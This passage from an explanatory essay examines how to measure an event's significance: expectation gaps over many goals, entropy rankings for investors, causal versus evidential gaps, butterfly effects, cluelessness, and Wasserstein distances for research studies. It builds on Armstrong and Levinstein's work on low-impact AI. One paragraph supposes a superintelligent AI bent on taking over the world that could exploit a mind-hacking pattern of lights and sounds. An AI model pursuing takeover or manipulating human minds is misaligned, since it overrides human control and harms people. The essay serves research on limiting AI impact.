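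Suppose a village has 100 residents with one goal each. A landslide would cause gaps of 0.9 for two residents and none for the rest, a fishing ban would cause gaps of 0.3 for thirty residents, and a tax would cause gaps of 0.1 for everyone.

| Rule | Landslide | Fishing ban | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average gap | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 90th percentile | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
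| Soft maximum, β = 3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Soft maximum, β = 10 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The largest gap does not depend on how many people an event affects, so the tax would score the same if only one resident had to pay it. The average makes the landslide look trivial because 98 residents are unharmed. The 90th percentile would stay at zero even if the landslide ruined nine residents instead of two. The soft maximum depends on both the size and the number of the gaps, and β sets the balance between them. The landslide comes first when β is 10, the fishing ban when it is 3, and the tax when it is 1. There is no obvious reason to prefer one of these values.

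Duplicate goals are another problem for every rule except the largest gap. If ten people want exactly the same thing, someone has to decide whether to count that goal once or ten times. Ten seems right if the people are residents of a village. But if an AI system generated the goals to fill out a family, the number of near-copies may be an accident of how it generated them.

We also need a rule for combining gaps across background facts. The merchant's gap from the canal is 0.5 if the rival port has burned down and 0.3 if it is still standing. Taking the largest gap gives 0.5, even if the chance of a fire is one in a million. Averaging the sizes of the gaps, weighted by probability, seems better for measuring significance. It gives 0.4 when a fire is as likely as not and almost exactly 0.3 when a fire is very unlikely. In the two-coin example, the average is still 1, because the gaps of 1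 and −1 don't cancel when we ignore their signs.

### Comparing an event with other facts

Armstrong called the gap for a single goal an "uncalibrated" estimate of importance and tried to calibrate it by comparing X with something else. For one goal, this comparison needs no common unit, because rescaling the goal doesn't change the ratio between any two of its gaps.

We could compare X with a large set of ordinary facts. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a low-impact X not to stand out among them, and we could turn this into a score by counting how many of the facts have smaller gaps than X. But this score depends on which facts are in the set. If X has a larger gap than 50 facts out of 100, it looks average. If we then add 900 trivial facts with smaller gaps, X ranks above 950 out of 1,000, though its own gap hasn't changed.

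Redundant facts are hard to remove because a fact is redundant only relative to other facts. If 100 reliable newspapers report who won an election, any one report has as large a gap as the result itself. Once we have read one, the other 99 have no gap. A report's rank therefore depends on whether we read it first.

Compressing the evidence removes the repetition but creates another problem. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to win an election, and a garden plant is equally likely to be a rose or a fern. One file records the winner in its first bit and the plant in its second. Another file also records the plant in its second bit, but its first bit records whether the facts "match", meaning Alice with a rose or Bob with a fern. Both files contain the same information in two bits.

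For the goal that Alice wins, the winner's bit in the first file has a gap of 1 and the plant's bit has a gap of 0. In the second file, neither bit has a gap by itself, but each has a gap of 1 if we know the other, so the plant's bit is as important as the other bit. Since compression gives no reason to prefer the first file to the second, a ranking of compressed bits can't reliably rank events.

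In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong thought it might be more rewarding to ask instead whether X changes the relative importance of other facts. His example is the possibility that some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack the human mind. If nobody builds a superintelligent AI in the next year, that possibility matters less than the name of the next US president. If someone builds one with the goal of taking over the world, it matters more, because the AI could exploit it.

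In the harbour example with the canal, the merchant's chance of good trade is 0.9 if the rival port has burned down and 0.5 if it hasn't, so news of the fire has a gap of 0.4. Without the canal, the chances are 0.4 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.2. The canal therefore makes the fire twice as important to the merchant. This seems to capture part of what people mean by a turning point, which is that other things matter differently afterwards. But the earlier problems remain, because we still have to choose which other facts to include and how to combine the changes.

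### Comparing an event with a powerful agent or a death

In 2015 Armstrong suggested comparing the AI with other agents. For each goal in a large class, one imagines creating an agent that tries to achieve it as fully as possible. If the AI has little impact, switching it on should matter far less to the goal than creating this agent would. For other events, the difference that creating the agent would make could serve as the unit for each goal. A canal might then score a tenth for trade if it would increase trade a tenth as much as creating an agent devoted to trade would.

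An extremely capable agent could fill much of the universe with whatever it wanted, so almost everything that has ever happened would score close to zero by comparison. Armstrong also considered a weak agent that humans could easily stop, which would give more useful numbers. But we would have to decide how weak it is and what resources it starts with, and he thought resources were very hard to define in the abstract.

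Armstrong also proposed using the death of one human as the benchmark, so that the AI would have to be about as unimportant as a single person. This is easier to understand, but the result varies greatly between goals. For the goal of national income, the canal's gap might be 10,000 times that of a typical death. For the goals of the dead person's family, the death is far more important than the canal. For a goal about herons, the death probably has almost no gap, so dividing the canal's gap by it gives an enormous number. If we took the largest ratio, the heron goal would determine the score. The choice of person also matters, since a president's death would affect many more goals than a hermit's. Armstrong hoped to define a generic death instead, but that requires averaging over people, and someone has to choose the weights.

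### A complete ranking for investors

Economists have found a way to rank all sources of information without benchmarks, by restricting whose decisions count. Blackwell's ordering leaves most sources unranked because it requires agreement in every decision. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2011), in *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, consider only investors who never risk losing everything and who don't become more willing to risk a given share of their wealth as they get richer. These investors can always decline to invest, and no investment has a positive expected return before they receive information. For example, if three states are equally likely, an investment that pays −7, 2 and 3 loses money on average, but it becomes attractive to an investor who learns that the first state is false.

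One source ranks above another if, at any price and level of wealth where all these investors would refuse to buy the first, they would all refuse to buy the second too. Cabrales and colleagues prove that this ranks every pair of sources, and that the better source is the one that reduces *entropy* more on average. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the states have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

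H(q) = −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It appears here because the investor most willing to buy information is one whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. If fair bets are available on every state, this investor divides their wealth among the bets in proportion to the probabilities they currently assign to the states. Better information raises their expected utility by exactly the average reduction in entropy, measured with natural logarithms.

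For example, suppose candidates A, B and C are equally likely to win an election. One source reports whether C won. Another reports whether A won, and its only error is that it reports a win for A one time in ten when B won. The first source reduces entropy by 0.92 bits and the second by 0.79. The logarithmic investor would pay up to 47 per cent of their wealth for the first and 42 per cent for the second.

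The ranking can fail outside this class of decisions. For example, someone offered a prize for guessing whether A won will be right two thirds of the time with the first source and 29 times out of 30 with the second.

We can use the same method to rank events if we limit the states to things we care about. If the canal has a probability of 1/2, learning whether the town dug it reduces the entropy of the four conditions of trade by 0.15 bits, which is worth about 10 per cent of the logarithmic investor's wealth. But if the states are complete worlds, learning the answer to any yes-or-no question with even odds reduces entropy by one bit, so the canal and the garden plant would tie. The choice of states therefore affects the ranking in much the same way as the choice of goals does in the importance measure.

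The ranking also depends on the prior. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no numerical score can produce a ranking that holds for every prior. *Entropy and the value of information for investors: The prior-free implications* (Shorrer, 2018) shows that requiring agreement across all priors leaves some sources unranked, but ranks more of them than Blackwell's ordering does.

A different class of investors can produce a different complete ranking. *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2017) allows investors to go into debt and ranks information together with its price. The score is the level of risk aversion at which an investor would be undecided about buying, assuming the investor's aversion to a bet of a given size doesn't depend on wealth. Halving the price doubles the score. If every possible message rules out at least one state, as with both election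 sources, the score is infinite because these investors can bet unlimited amounts against that state.

Now suppose that both sources make slightly more mistakes. One time in a thousand, the first is wrong about whether C won, and one time in a million, the second confuses A with C. The first source still reduces entropy more, by 0.91 bits compared with 0.79. But at a price of 1, the newer score is 2.2 for the first source and 4.2 for the second, because the second comes much closer to ruling a candidate out completely.

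## How the result depends on prior beliefs

Every gap in the harbour example comes from the surveyor's forecast, so another surveyor might use the same merchant's goal and scale and still score the canal differently. Even an accurate forecast can be misleading, because learning that an event happened is partly learning why it happened.

### A drug that looks deadly

Suppose a disease is severe in 20 per cent of patients and mild in the rest. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. Severe cases survive with probability 0.5 if they get the drug and 0.3 if they don't. Mild cases survive with probability 0.98 either way. The table shows what to expect among 1,000 patients.

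| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Expected survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 180 | 80 | 168.4 | 0.648 |
| No drug | 20 | 720 | 711.6 | 0.962 |

Let X be "this patient got the drug", and let the goal be the patient's survival. The drug never lowers any patient's chance of survival. If every patient took it, the survival rate would be 0.884, and if none did, it would be 0.844, so the drug raises survival by 0.04. But the gap is 0.648 − 0.962 = −0.314, which makes the drug look very harmful.

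The gap correctly reflects the evidence. A relative who hears only that the patient is on the drug should become more worried, because doctors mostly give it to people who are very ill. If the 260 treated patients had gone without the drug, their survival rate would have been about 0.51. The drug therefore contributes about +0.14 to the gap, and the patients' worse initial health contributes about −0.45.

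The +0.14 is larger than the 0.04 because it concerns the patients who got the drug, most of whom could benefit from it. The drug is usually irrelevant to a patient picked at random. Even a purely causal measure therefore depends on which patients we consider and on how common severe cases are.

If the hospital had instead tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, the treated and untreated groups would have been equally ill on average, and the ordinary gap would have been 0.04. The random switch in Armstrong and Levinstein's design has the same purpose as the coin toss.

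Background facts don't solve the problem. The gap is +0.2 if we know that the patient is severely ill and 0 if we know that the case is mild. But the importance measure also includes the gap with no background facts, so the drug still scores 0.314.

### Hearing the news or changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein's footnote about counterfactual suppositions points to a long debate in decision theory. *Evidential* decision theorists evaluate an act by the expected utility given that someone performs it, while *causal* decision theorists evaluate it by what it would bring about. *Causal decision theory*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the difference between hearing of the act as news and imagining the universe edited to include it.

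The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several ways to calculate the causal version. Brian Skyrms's method separates the factors an act can't influence from those it can. We work out the expected utility for each possible combination of the fixed factors, and then average the results using the probabilities those factors had before the act. If the fixed factors are K₁, K₂ and so on, the causal gap is

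Σ P(Kᵢ) × [E(u|Kᵢ and X) − E(u|Kᵢ and not-X)].

In the hospital example, the fixed factor is how ill the patient was. The causal gap is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04, which is correct. The ordinary gap is wrong because it compares groups with different proportions of severe cases, 69 per cent among patients who got the drug and 3 per cent among those who did not.

Evidential decision theorists need not withhold the drug, because a doctor who has examined the patient knows how severe the case is, and the gap given that knowledge is never negative. The two theories differ when a choice is evidence about something the chooser can't observe. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, in which a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take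 that box alone.

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 990,000 dollars, and someone who takes both can expect 11,000. The evidential gap for taking one box is +979,000 dollars. The causal gap is −1,000 dollars, because the money is already in place and leaving the transparent box behind only costs 1,000 dollars. An evidential decision theorist would therefore consider the choice far more consequential than a causal decision theorist would.

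Gallow argues in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that following the evidential theory means managing the wrong kind of news, because the theory doesn't separate good news about what nature has provided from other good news. The separation matters for the drug's gap because the −0.45 part is news about the patients' condition, and only the +0.14 part is news about what the drug did for them.

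The causal gap seems clearly better as a definition of significance. When people call an event consequential, they usually mean that it made things happen, and a falling barometer isn't consequential just because a storm tends to follow. An evidential decision theorist could agree, since evidential decision theory is about how to choose and is compatible with the fact that the barometer doesn't affect the storm. The ordinary gap is still the right measure of how much the news should change someone's expectations.

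The causal gap can also help with famous past events, for which the ordinary gap is undefined. A sentence such as "if the town had not dug the canal, trade would have collapsed" still makes sense. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of such sentences to calculate expected utility. On his account, the sentence is true if trade collapses in the nearest possible world without the canal. Skyrms's formula doesn't help here, because it contains probabilities given not-X.

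The drawback is that someone has to decide what the event could influence. That is easy for a patient's illness before treatment, but much harder for a town's wealth, which may be both a cause and a result of its canal.

### Breakfasts and butterflies

Almost everything has effects, and a causal measure has to allow for this. Armstrong and Levinstein's capricious voter ate apricots and so voted for Alice, and that vote decided the election. The gap can still be zero. Suppose a million other people vote, each equally likely to choose Alice or Bob. On some days apricots make the voter prefer Alice and biscuits make the voter prefer Bob. On just as many days the effect is reversed, and nobody can tell which kind of day it is. Alice then has a 0.5 probability of winning whichever breakfast the voter eats.

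This result depends on the order of the calculation. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong says to estimate the probability of an outcome in each case first, then take the size of the difference. If we estimated the size of the difference directly, chaos would ruin the measure. Someone who suspected that an event would shift a hurricane to another part of the world would estimate a large difference, even with no idea where the hurricane would go.

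Let u₁ be the utility the world would have with X and u₀ the utility without it. Armstrong's order gives |E(u₁ − u₀)|, and the other order gives E|u₁ − u₀|. For the breakfast, the first is 0 and the second is about 0.0008, the probability that the other million votes are exactly tied. The difference is much larger for a sneeze and a hurricane. Suppose a hurricane hits Florida in one year out of ten, and that sneezing now would effectively redraw next year's outcome independently at the same odds. The outcomes with and without the sneeze would then differ with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the second order would count every sneeze as a major event.

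In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued largely about which of these quantities matters. Yudkowsky objected that no event's effects stay small, since even those of electrons moving through a computer's circuits spread and grow. Christiano accepted this, but replied that a chaotic system with many random inputs settles into a distribution of outcomes, which hardly changes when one input does. He thought this would hold even for an omniscient observer if some inputs were truly random, because nothing he did now would noticeably change the odds of a coin toss tomorrow.

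In his model of a hurricane, flipping any one of a million small events flips the outcome, so how much an observer learns from one of them, such as a sneeze, depends on how well they can predict the others. If the observer can predict each of n other events with accuracy a, learning whether the sneeze happened makes a difference of (2a − 1)ⁿ to the probability of a hurricane. With an accuracy of 99 per cent, this is 0.98 if there is one other event, 0.13 if there are 100, and less than two billionths if there are 1,000.

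A commenter objected that this "background probability" reflects only the observer's ignorance, since physics determines that a hurricane happens without the sneeze and doesn't happen with it. Christiano answered that the argument also works in a deterministic universe, provided the observer has limited computing power. He cited Yao's XOR lemma, which implies, roughly, that if many separate yes-or-no facts are each somewhat hard to compute, it is extremely hard to compute whether an odd number of them are true.

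The two sides can both be right because they were talking about different things, as Park explains in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*. Each possible state of the weather can be treated as a point in a space. If the weather is chaotic, two points that start close together soon move far apart. But a region of starting points, such as all the ways a butterfly might flap its wings, stretches into thin filaments that eventually spread evenly through the space, like ink stirred into water. The region in which the butterfly doesn't flap spreads in the same way. After enough time, the same fraction of each region ends in a tornado, so the probability of a tornado is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps.

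Yet Park also argues that if the butterfly flapped and a tornado later formed, the tornado did depend on the flap. Changing the flap would have randomized the weather again, and because tornadoes are very rare at any given place and time, the new outcome would almost certainly not have included one.

The drug example is a reason to adopt the causal gap, but the gap can mislead if we compare what actually happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. The tornado then has a probability of one with the butterfly's flap and almost zero without it, so the flap gets nearly the maximum score. Park describes a similar error. Suppose someone rides a motorcycle to work instead of taking the safer bus, and arrives unharmed. If we treat the ride's safe outcome as certain but give the bus only its usual odds, the motorcycle looks safer. We can avoid this error by estimating both sides of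 the causal gap from beliefs that someone could have held before the event, as Skyrms's formula does. The breakfast then scores zero and the drug 0.04.

It isn't settled whether real butterflies have this power. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) conclude in *Butterfly effects*, a letter to *Physics Today*, that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out the tiny disturbance. Palmer (2024), in a reply also titled *Butterfly effects*, answers that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect, and that recent work suggests large-scale flows may be sensitive even to the motion of individual molecules. The gap is about zero in either case, whether the flap makes no difference or an unpredictable one.

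*Does butterfly affect?*, a forum post, proposes a similar test for hurricanes. The test is to add a little random noise to a chaotic system at every moment and see whether the butterfly still shifts the whole range of possible outcomes. Typically, the effect of one flap is too small to distinguish from the noise.

Mixing of this kind also reduces the scores of large events if the goals are far enough in the future. If a war's only effect on the weather a thousand years later were to replace one random draw with another from the same distribution, its gap for goals about that weather would be close to zero. Human history probably doesn't mix so thoroughly, since a war could have permanent effects, such as human extinction.

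### Cluelessness

Moral philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". If the rightness of an act depends even partly on its consequences, and most of its consequences are unforeseeable, nobody seems able to tell which acts are right. James Lenman made this objection in 2000, and Greaves answers part of it in *Cluelessness*.

Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children they have. Everything those children go on to do is partly a result of the good deed. We can't expect all these effects to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will typically be about 80 units away from zero, and this distance tends to grow with the number of effects. The true difference in value between helping and not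 helping is therefore probably huge, and nobody has any idea whether it is positive or negative.

Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expected value. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If we give the two stories in each pair equal probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, and only the foreseeable effects remain. These include very unlikely effects, as long as we have some reason to think the act makes them more or less likely. The same reasoning makes the voter's breakfast unimportant.

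Lenman objects that this relies on a *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. Suppose all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The probability that the cover is red should be 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are red, blue, green and seven other colours.

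If Lenman is right, the breakfast has no particular gap, large or small, because nothing would be wrong with the beliefs of someone who was 90 per cent sure, for no reason, that apricots favoured Alice. Greaves replies that the contradiction rules out only the unlimited version of the principle. We rely on some version of the principle when we assume that an unfamiliar coin is as likely to land heads as tails, and she argues that medical statistics needs one too. Nobody knows exactly how to state the correct version, but she thinks it clearly covers pairs of stories that are exact mirror images.

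This reply seems to work for breakfasts and sneezes, where we can swap the two options without changing anything we know. It doesn't cover events where the arguments on one side differ in kind from those on the other.

### How background facts can bring the problem back

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula can include background facts, and these can undo their solution to the breakfast problem. The table shows Alice's chances under different assumptions about what we know.

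| Background facts | Alice's chance given apricots | Alice's chance given biscuits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The other votes are tied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Today, apricots favour Alice and biscuits favour Bob | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | 0.0008 |
| Both facts | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both facts are compatible with either breakfast. If the stock of background facts contains them, their combination gives the breakfast the highest possible score on the importance measure, which is what Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to avoid. The example has the same structure as the two coins, so no purely mathematical rule can count the first coin as important without also counting the breakfast.

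The problem is much worse if there is no limit on the stock of facts we can assume. For example, "Alice wins if and only if the plant in Armstrong's garden is a rose" could be true whether or not the plant is a rose, and once we assume it, whether the plant is a rose determines whether Alice wins. We could invent a similar fact for almost any event and outcome, so nearly every event would score 1.

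One restriction is to admit only facts that were settled before the event. This removes the invented link between the plant and the election. It also helps with butterflies, because Park shows that even if we know the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere, a tornado is still about equally likely whether or not the butterfly flaps. To make the probabilities differ, we would also have to know exactly how the butterfly would flap or stay still. But the restriction doesn't always help with breakfasts. If everyone else had voted by post the day before, the tie would already be settled, so the restriction would admit it even though the ballots were still sealed.

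Another restriction is to admit only facts that someone could reasonably have known, such as the news that a rival port has burned down, but not the contents of sealed ballots. This fits ordinary judgements best, but there is no sharp line between what people could and couldn't have known.

Averaging the sizes of the gaps, weighted by probability, would lower the breakfast's score to 0.0008, because ties are rare. This doesn't help in Christiano's model of the hurricane. Once we know all the other inputs, the sneeze always decides the outcome, so the average is 1. Averaging gives low scores to events that matter only in rare circumstances, but it still gives high scores to events that always matter in a direction nobody can foresee.

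### What a better forecaster would see

Ignorance can also hide consequences that should count. Suppose a ship carrying plague-infected rats docks, and the harbourmaster believes that bad air causes plague. The harbourmaster's expectations about the town's health are the same with and without the ship, so the gap is zero. A doctor who understood the disease would find a large gap.

Armstrong and Levinstein treat this dependence as partly useful. Discussing another of their definitions, they note that if an AI has trouble predicting some feature of the world, its probabilities for that feature with and without X are likely to be closer together, which helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. Naiff and Goel are more concerned that the judgement of what counts as low impact should stay close to human intuition as the AI's picture of the world improves. They point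 out that human judgements shift too. For example, someone who loses their religious faith may stop regarding private blasphemy as a momentous act.

Scores can rise with knowledge, as the election example shows. Suppose we know that apricots favour Alice today, and a pollster has discovered how most of the other people will vote. Those votes are evenly split.

| Other votes still uncertain | Gap for the breakfast |
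|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| None | 1 |

If the pollster had discovered that Alice was ahead by more votes than remained uncertain, the gap would have fallen to zero instead. So a better forecaster doesn't give every event a higher score. But better forecasters give scores that are at least as high on average when their extra evidence has nothing to do with whether X happens, as with other people's voting intentions. This is because the gaps the forecaster might have after seeing such evidence average, with their signs, to the gap before seeing it, and ignoring the signs cannot lower that average.

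The rule fails if the evidence is connected to X, because better information can then remove a misleading correlation. In the hospital, a forecaster who doesn't know how ill the patients are finds a gap of 0.314 in size, while one who does know finds gaps of 0.2 for severe cases and 0 for mild ones, which average 0.04.

A measure of significance needs a forecaster who knows enough to see that plague matters, but not so much that even trivial events, such as what someone eats for breakfast, count as decisive. The best experts of the time might be a reasonable choice for judging what people should have expected. For understanding history, we would probably want to give them later discoveries about how the world works, such as the cause of plague, without telling them how particular events turned out. This standard is sensible, but it is still a choice, and different choices will change the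 scores.

### When the alternative would be bizarre

Even a good forecaster has trouble with events that are almost certain, because the few worlds where they don't happen may be very strange. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem for their AI. If the signal to switch it on failed, its builders would probably question their estimate of how likely a failure was, and then try to switch it on again. The world without the AI would therefore be unusual in other ways too.

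The harbour example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a probability of 0.004 that a war will break out and stop work on the canal. The merchant's chance of good trade is 0.7 with the canal, 0.3 without it in peacetime, and 0.05 if there is a war. If the canal has a prior probability of 1/4, nearly all the worlds without it are peaceful, and the gap between the merchant's chances with and without it is 0.40. Now suppose the council has approved and funded the canal, and its probability has risen to 0.995. The remaining probability that it fails is 0.005, of which war accounts for 0.004. The merchant's chance of good trade without the canal falls to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10, and the gap grows to 0.60.

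The canal's absence has become a sign of war, though the canal is no more useful than before. The causal gap avoids this error if we treat the war as a factor that the canal can't influence, because war is then equally likely with or without the canal.

We also have to say what not-X includes. For "the butterfly doesn't flap", Park considers only small changes to what the butterfly actually did, since covering every other possibility would include worlds in which the butterfly is in Japan. For the canal, a small change might be that the council rejected the plan by one vote. But the council might then have built a railway instead, and a canal that replaces a railway is much less consequential than one that replaces nothing.

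### Reporting more than one answer

Since reasonable people have different priors, we could calculate the gap for each of several priors and report the range. If the merchant's gap for a canal stays between 0.35 and 0.45 across all credible priors, the canal is a much safer example of a consequential event than if the gap ranges from 0 to 0.8.

We should compare two events within each prior, though. Suppose one surveyor gives the canal a gap of 0.4 and a new lighthouse 0.3, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The two events' ranges overlap, but both surveyors rank the canal higher. The set of priors must also be limited, because if it contained every possible prior, almost any event could have almost any gap, just as every event ties when every goal counts.

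Ranges are especially useful for what Greaves calls *complex* cluelessness. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators can estimate how many children's deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we have no reason to assume that they cancel exactly. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this situation should have a set of probability functions instead of one.

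Suppose a saved child gains 60 years of life, and the effects on everyone else are worth +100, 0 and −160 years under three priors in the set. The gaps for total welfare are then +160, +60 and −100. Saving the child is good for the world under the first two priors and bad under the third, but it matters under all three. A measure that ignores signs can therefore be more robust than advice about what to do. This robustness is fragile, however, because someone who split their confidence between the first and third priors in the right proportion would have a gap of zero.

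Requiring agreement among priors also leaves many comparisons unsettled. Under the *maximality rule*, a person may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function in their set. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that a rule of this kind is plausible under deep uncertainty, and that many priorities proposed by effective altruists are in tension with it. Ranking events only when every prior agrees would create similar difficulties, probably worst for events with large and obscure long-term effects.

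How we treat a range also depends on whether we can tell simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. Greaves recommends equal probabilities in simple cases, which makes the gap zero. For complex cases she considers a set of probabilities, so the gap can be anywhere in a wide range. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

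If that is right, we might need a set of priors even for breakfasts and sneezes. The breakfast would remain unimportant because the other votes are so unlikely to be tied. Even if the set included some people who were 90 per cent sure that apricots favoured Alice and others who were equally sure that apricots favoured Bob, the gap would only range from about −0.0006 to +0.0006. The sneeze might not remain unimportant, because its gap could be 0.8 in size if the set included someone who was 90 per cent sure that sneezing would prevent a hurricane and 10 per cent sure that it would cause one.

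## Measurements made on real events and studies

The surveyor's forecast for the harbour is invented, but several groups of researchers have measured how much real news changed people's expectations, using scientific literature, forecasters and market prices as sources. None used anything like a wide family of goals, so the meaning of each number depends on whose goals they counted.

### How much a study teaches

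Mikhaeil and Green (2025), in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, treat a study as an event that changes the beliefs of a research community. They describe what the community believes about some quantity, such as the effect of a policy, by one probability distribution before the study (the prior) and another after it (the *posterior*). The amount learned is the *Wasserstein-2 distance* between the two. This is the square root of the least cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability costs the amount moved times the square of the distance. If both distributions are bell curves, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the distance is

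W₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)²).

The community can learn from a study by changing its best estimate or how sure it is of that estimate. Becoming less sure also counts as learning, for example when a new study reveals fraud in earlier work.

The table shows four results that might follow from a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Squared change in mean | Squared change in standard deviation | Distance |
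|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 56.25 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 81 | 9.0 |

(The paper's table misprints the 9 as 49, but its distance of 5.8 is correct.) The study in the last row leaves the best estimate at zero, but it is as informative as the one in the second row because it nearly rules out a large effect in either direction.

Mikhaeil and Green apply the formula to four experiments on American campaign lawn signs. The experimenters chose at random which precincts would get signs, then compared the candidates' vote shares. Campaign professionals had mostly relied on hunches, so Mikhaeil and Green assume a vague and sceptical prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

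| Experiment | Estimated effect (standard error) | Mean belief afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (1.7) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −1.4 (5.7) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 (0.9) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −1.2 (2.6) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The distances add up to 5.4, but the distance from the original prior to the final belief is 4.6, because the mean rose to 2.2 and then fell back.

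Experiment 3 was the most precise of the four, but it scores far lower than experiment 1, mostly because it came later. If experiment 3 had come first, its distance would have been 4.5, and experiment 1, right after it, would have scored only 0.2. The absolute expectation gap also depended on order in the case of the guard and the guest, whose news was worth different amounts in different orders. The distance therefore measures how much news a study brought when it appeared, which is a poor guide to the study's quality.

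The score also depends on what the community had already ruled out. Mikhaeil and Green repeat the calculation for experiment 1 with a prior that assumes signs can't lose votes, and find that the community learns less. For example, if we cut off the negative half of the original prior, the distance falls from 4.0 to about 2.2. People with the original prior raise their estimate from 0 to 2.2, but those who were sure that signs can't lose votes lower theirs from 4.0 to 2.5.

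A very vague prior has the opposite effect. If the prior's standard deviation were 100 instead of 5, experiment 1 would score about 98, nearly all of it for ruling out effects that nobody seriously believed in. Mikhaeil and Green warn that the first study of a question tends to score highly for this reason, and they recommend getting priors from experts or from earlier research.

### Which goals the distance covers

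Mikhaeil and Green justify their choice of distance with an argument very close to Armstrong and Levinstein's. They consider a decision and ask how much its expected utility changes when the community replaces its prior with its posterior. For a single utility function, this is an expectation gap, except that it compares beliefs before and after the news instead of beliefs given X and given not-X. They want knowledge to be useful in many situations, so they consider many utility functions at once.

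A theorem from optimal transport connects Wasserstein-2 distance to expected utility. It applies to any continuous utility function that grows no faster than the square of the unknown quantity. For each such function, the change in expected utility stays below any chosen tolerance if the distance between the two distributions is small enough. A study that barely moves the distribution therefore barely changes how anyone with such a utility function should judge a decision.

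This is weaker than it may sound, because how small the distance must be depends on the utility function, including its arbitrary scale. The theorem also doesn't imply that a large distance matters to any particular person. Suppose a campaign manager budgets on the assumption that signs have no effect, and loses the square of the error. With a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 5, the expected loss is 25. If a study changes these to 3 and 4, the expected loss is 3² + 4², which is still 25, so the manager's gap is zero even though the distance is 3.2.

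The larger omission is that every goal in this family depends only on the quantity under study. Mikhaeil and Green acknowledge that their metric is "blind to the substantive importance of the research question itself". The metric also has the same units as the outcome, so measuring vote share as a fraction instead of in percentage points would change the 4.0 to 0.04. They suggest dividing by the prior's standard deviation, which gives 0.8 for experiment 1. But a vaccine trial could also score 0.8, and few people would call the two results equally consequential.

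Within a single field the distance seems much more useful, particularly for results that show little effect. In one of their examples, a lottery in New York gave some immigrants vouchers for the fee to become citizens. The experimenters estimated that citizenship raised income by 0.07 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12, so the result was not statistically significant. Earlier research had suggested a sizeable benefit. If the community expected an effect of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the result lowers both the expected effect and its standard deviation to 0.11, and the distance is 0.27. That is 0.9 of the prior's standard deviation, a larger share than for the first lawn-sign experiment.

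Funders could also use the distance before a study is run, by simulating its possible results and averaging how far each would move the community. The average depends on whose beliefs they use to simulate the results. Suppose most researchers think an effect is about 3, give or take 1, while a critic thinks the literature is biased and puts it at 0, give or take 3. A funder who trusts the critic should expect even a small pilot study to teach the community a lot, and to teach the critic less, because the critic already expects such results.

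### A measure that adds up

The statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed a different measure in 1956, for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. It is the fall in uncertainty from prior to posterior, with uncertainty measured by entropy. For bell curves this is

ln σ₀ − ln σ₁.

The four lawn-sign experiments score 1.13, 0.04, 0.69 and 0.04 on this measure, calculated from unrounded figures. They add up to 1.90, exactly the score for going from the original prior to the final belief in one step. Taking the experiments in a different order would change their individual scores but not the total.

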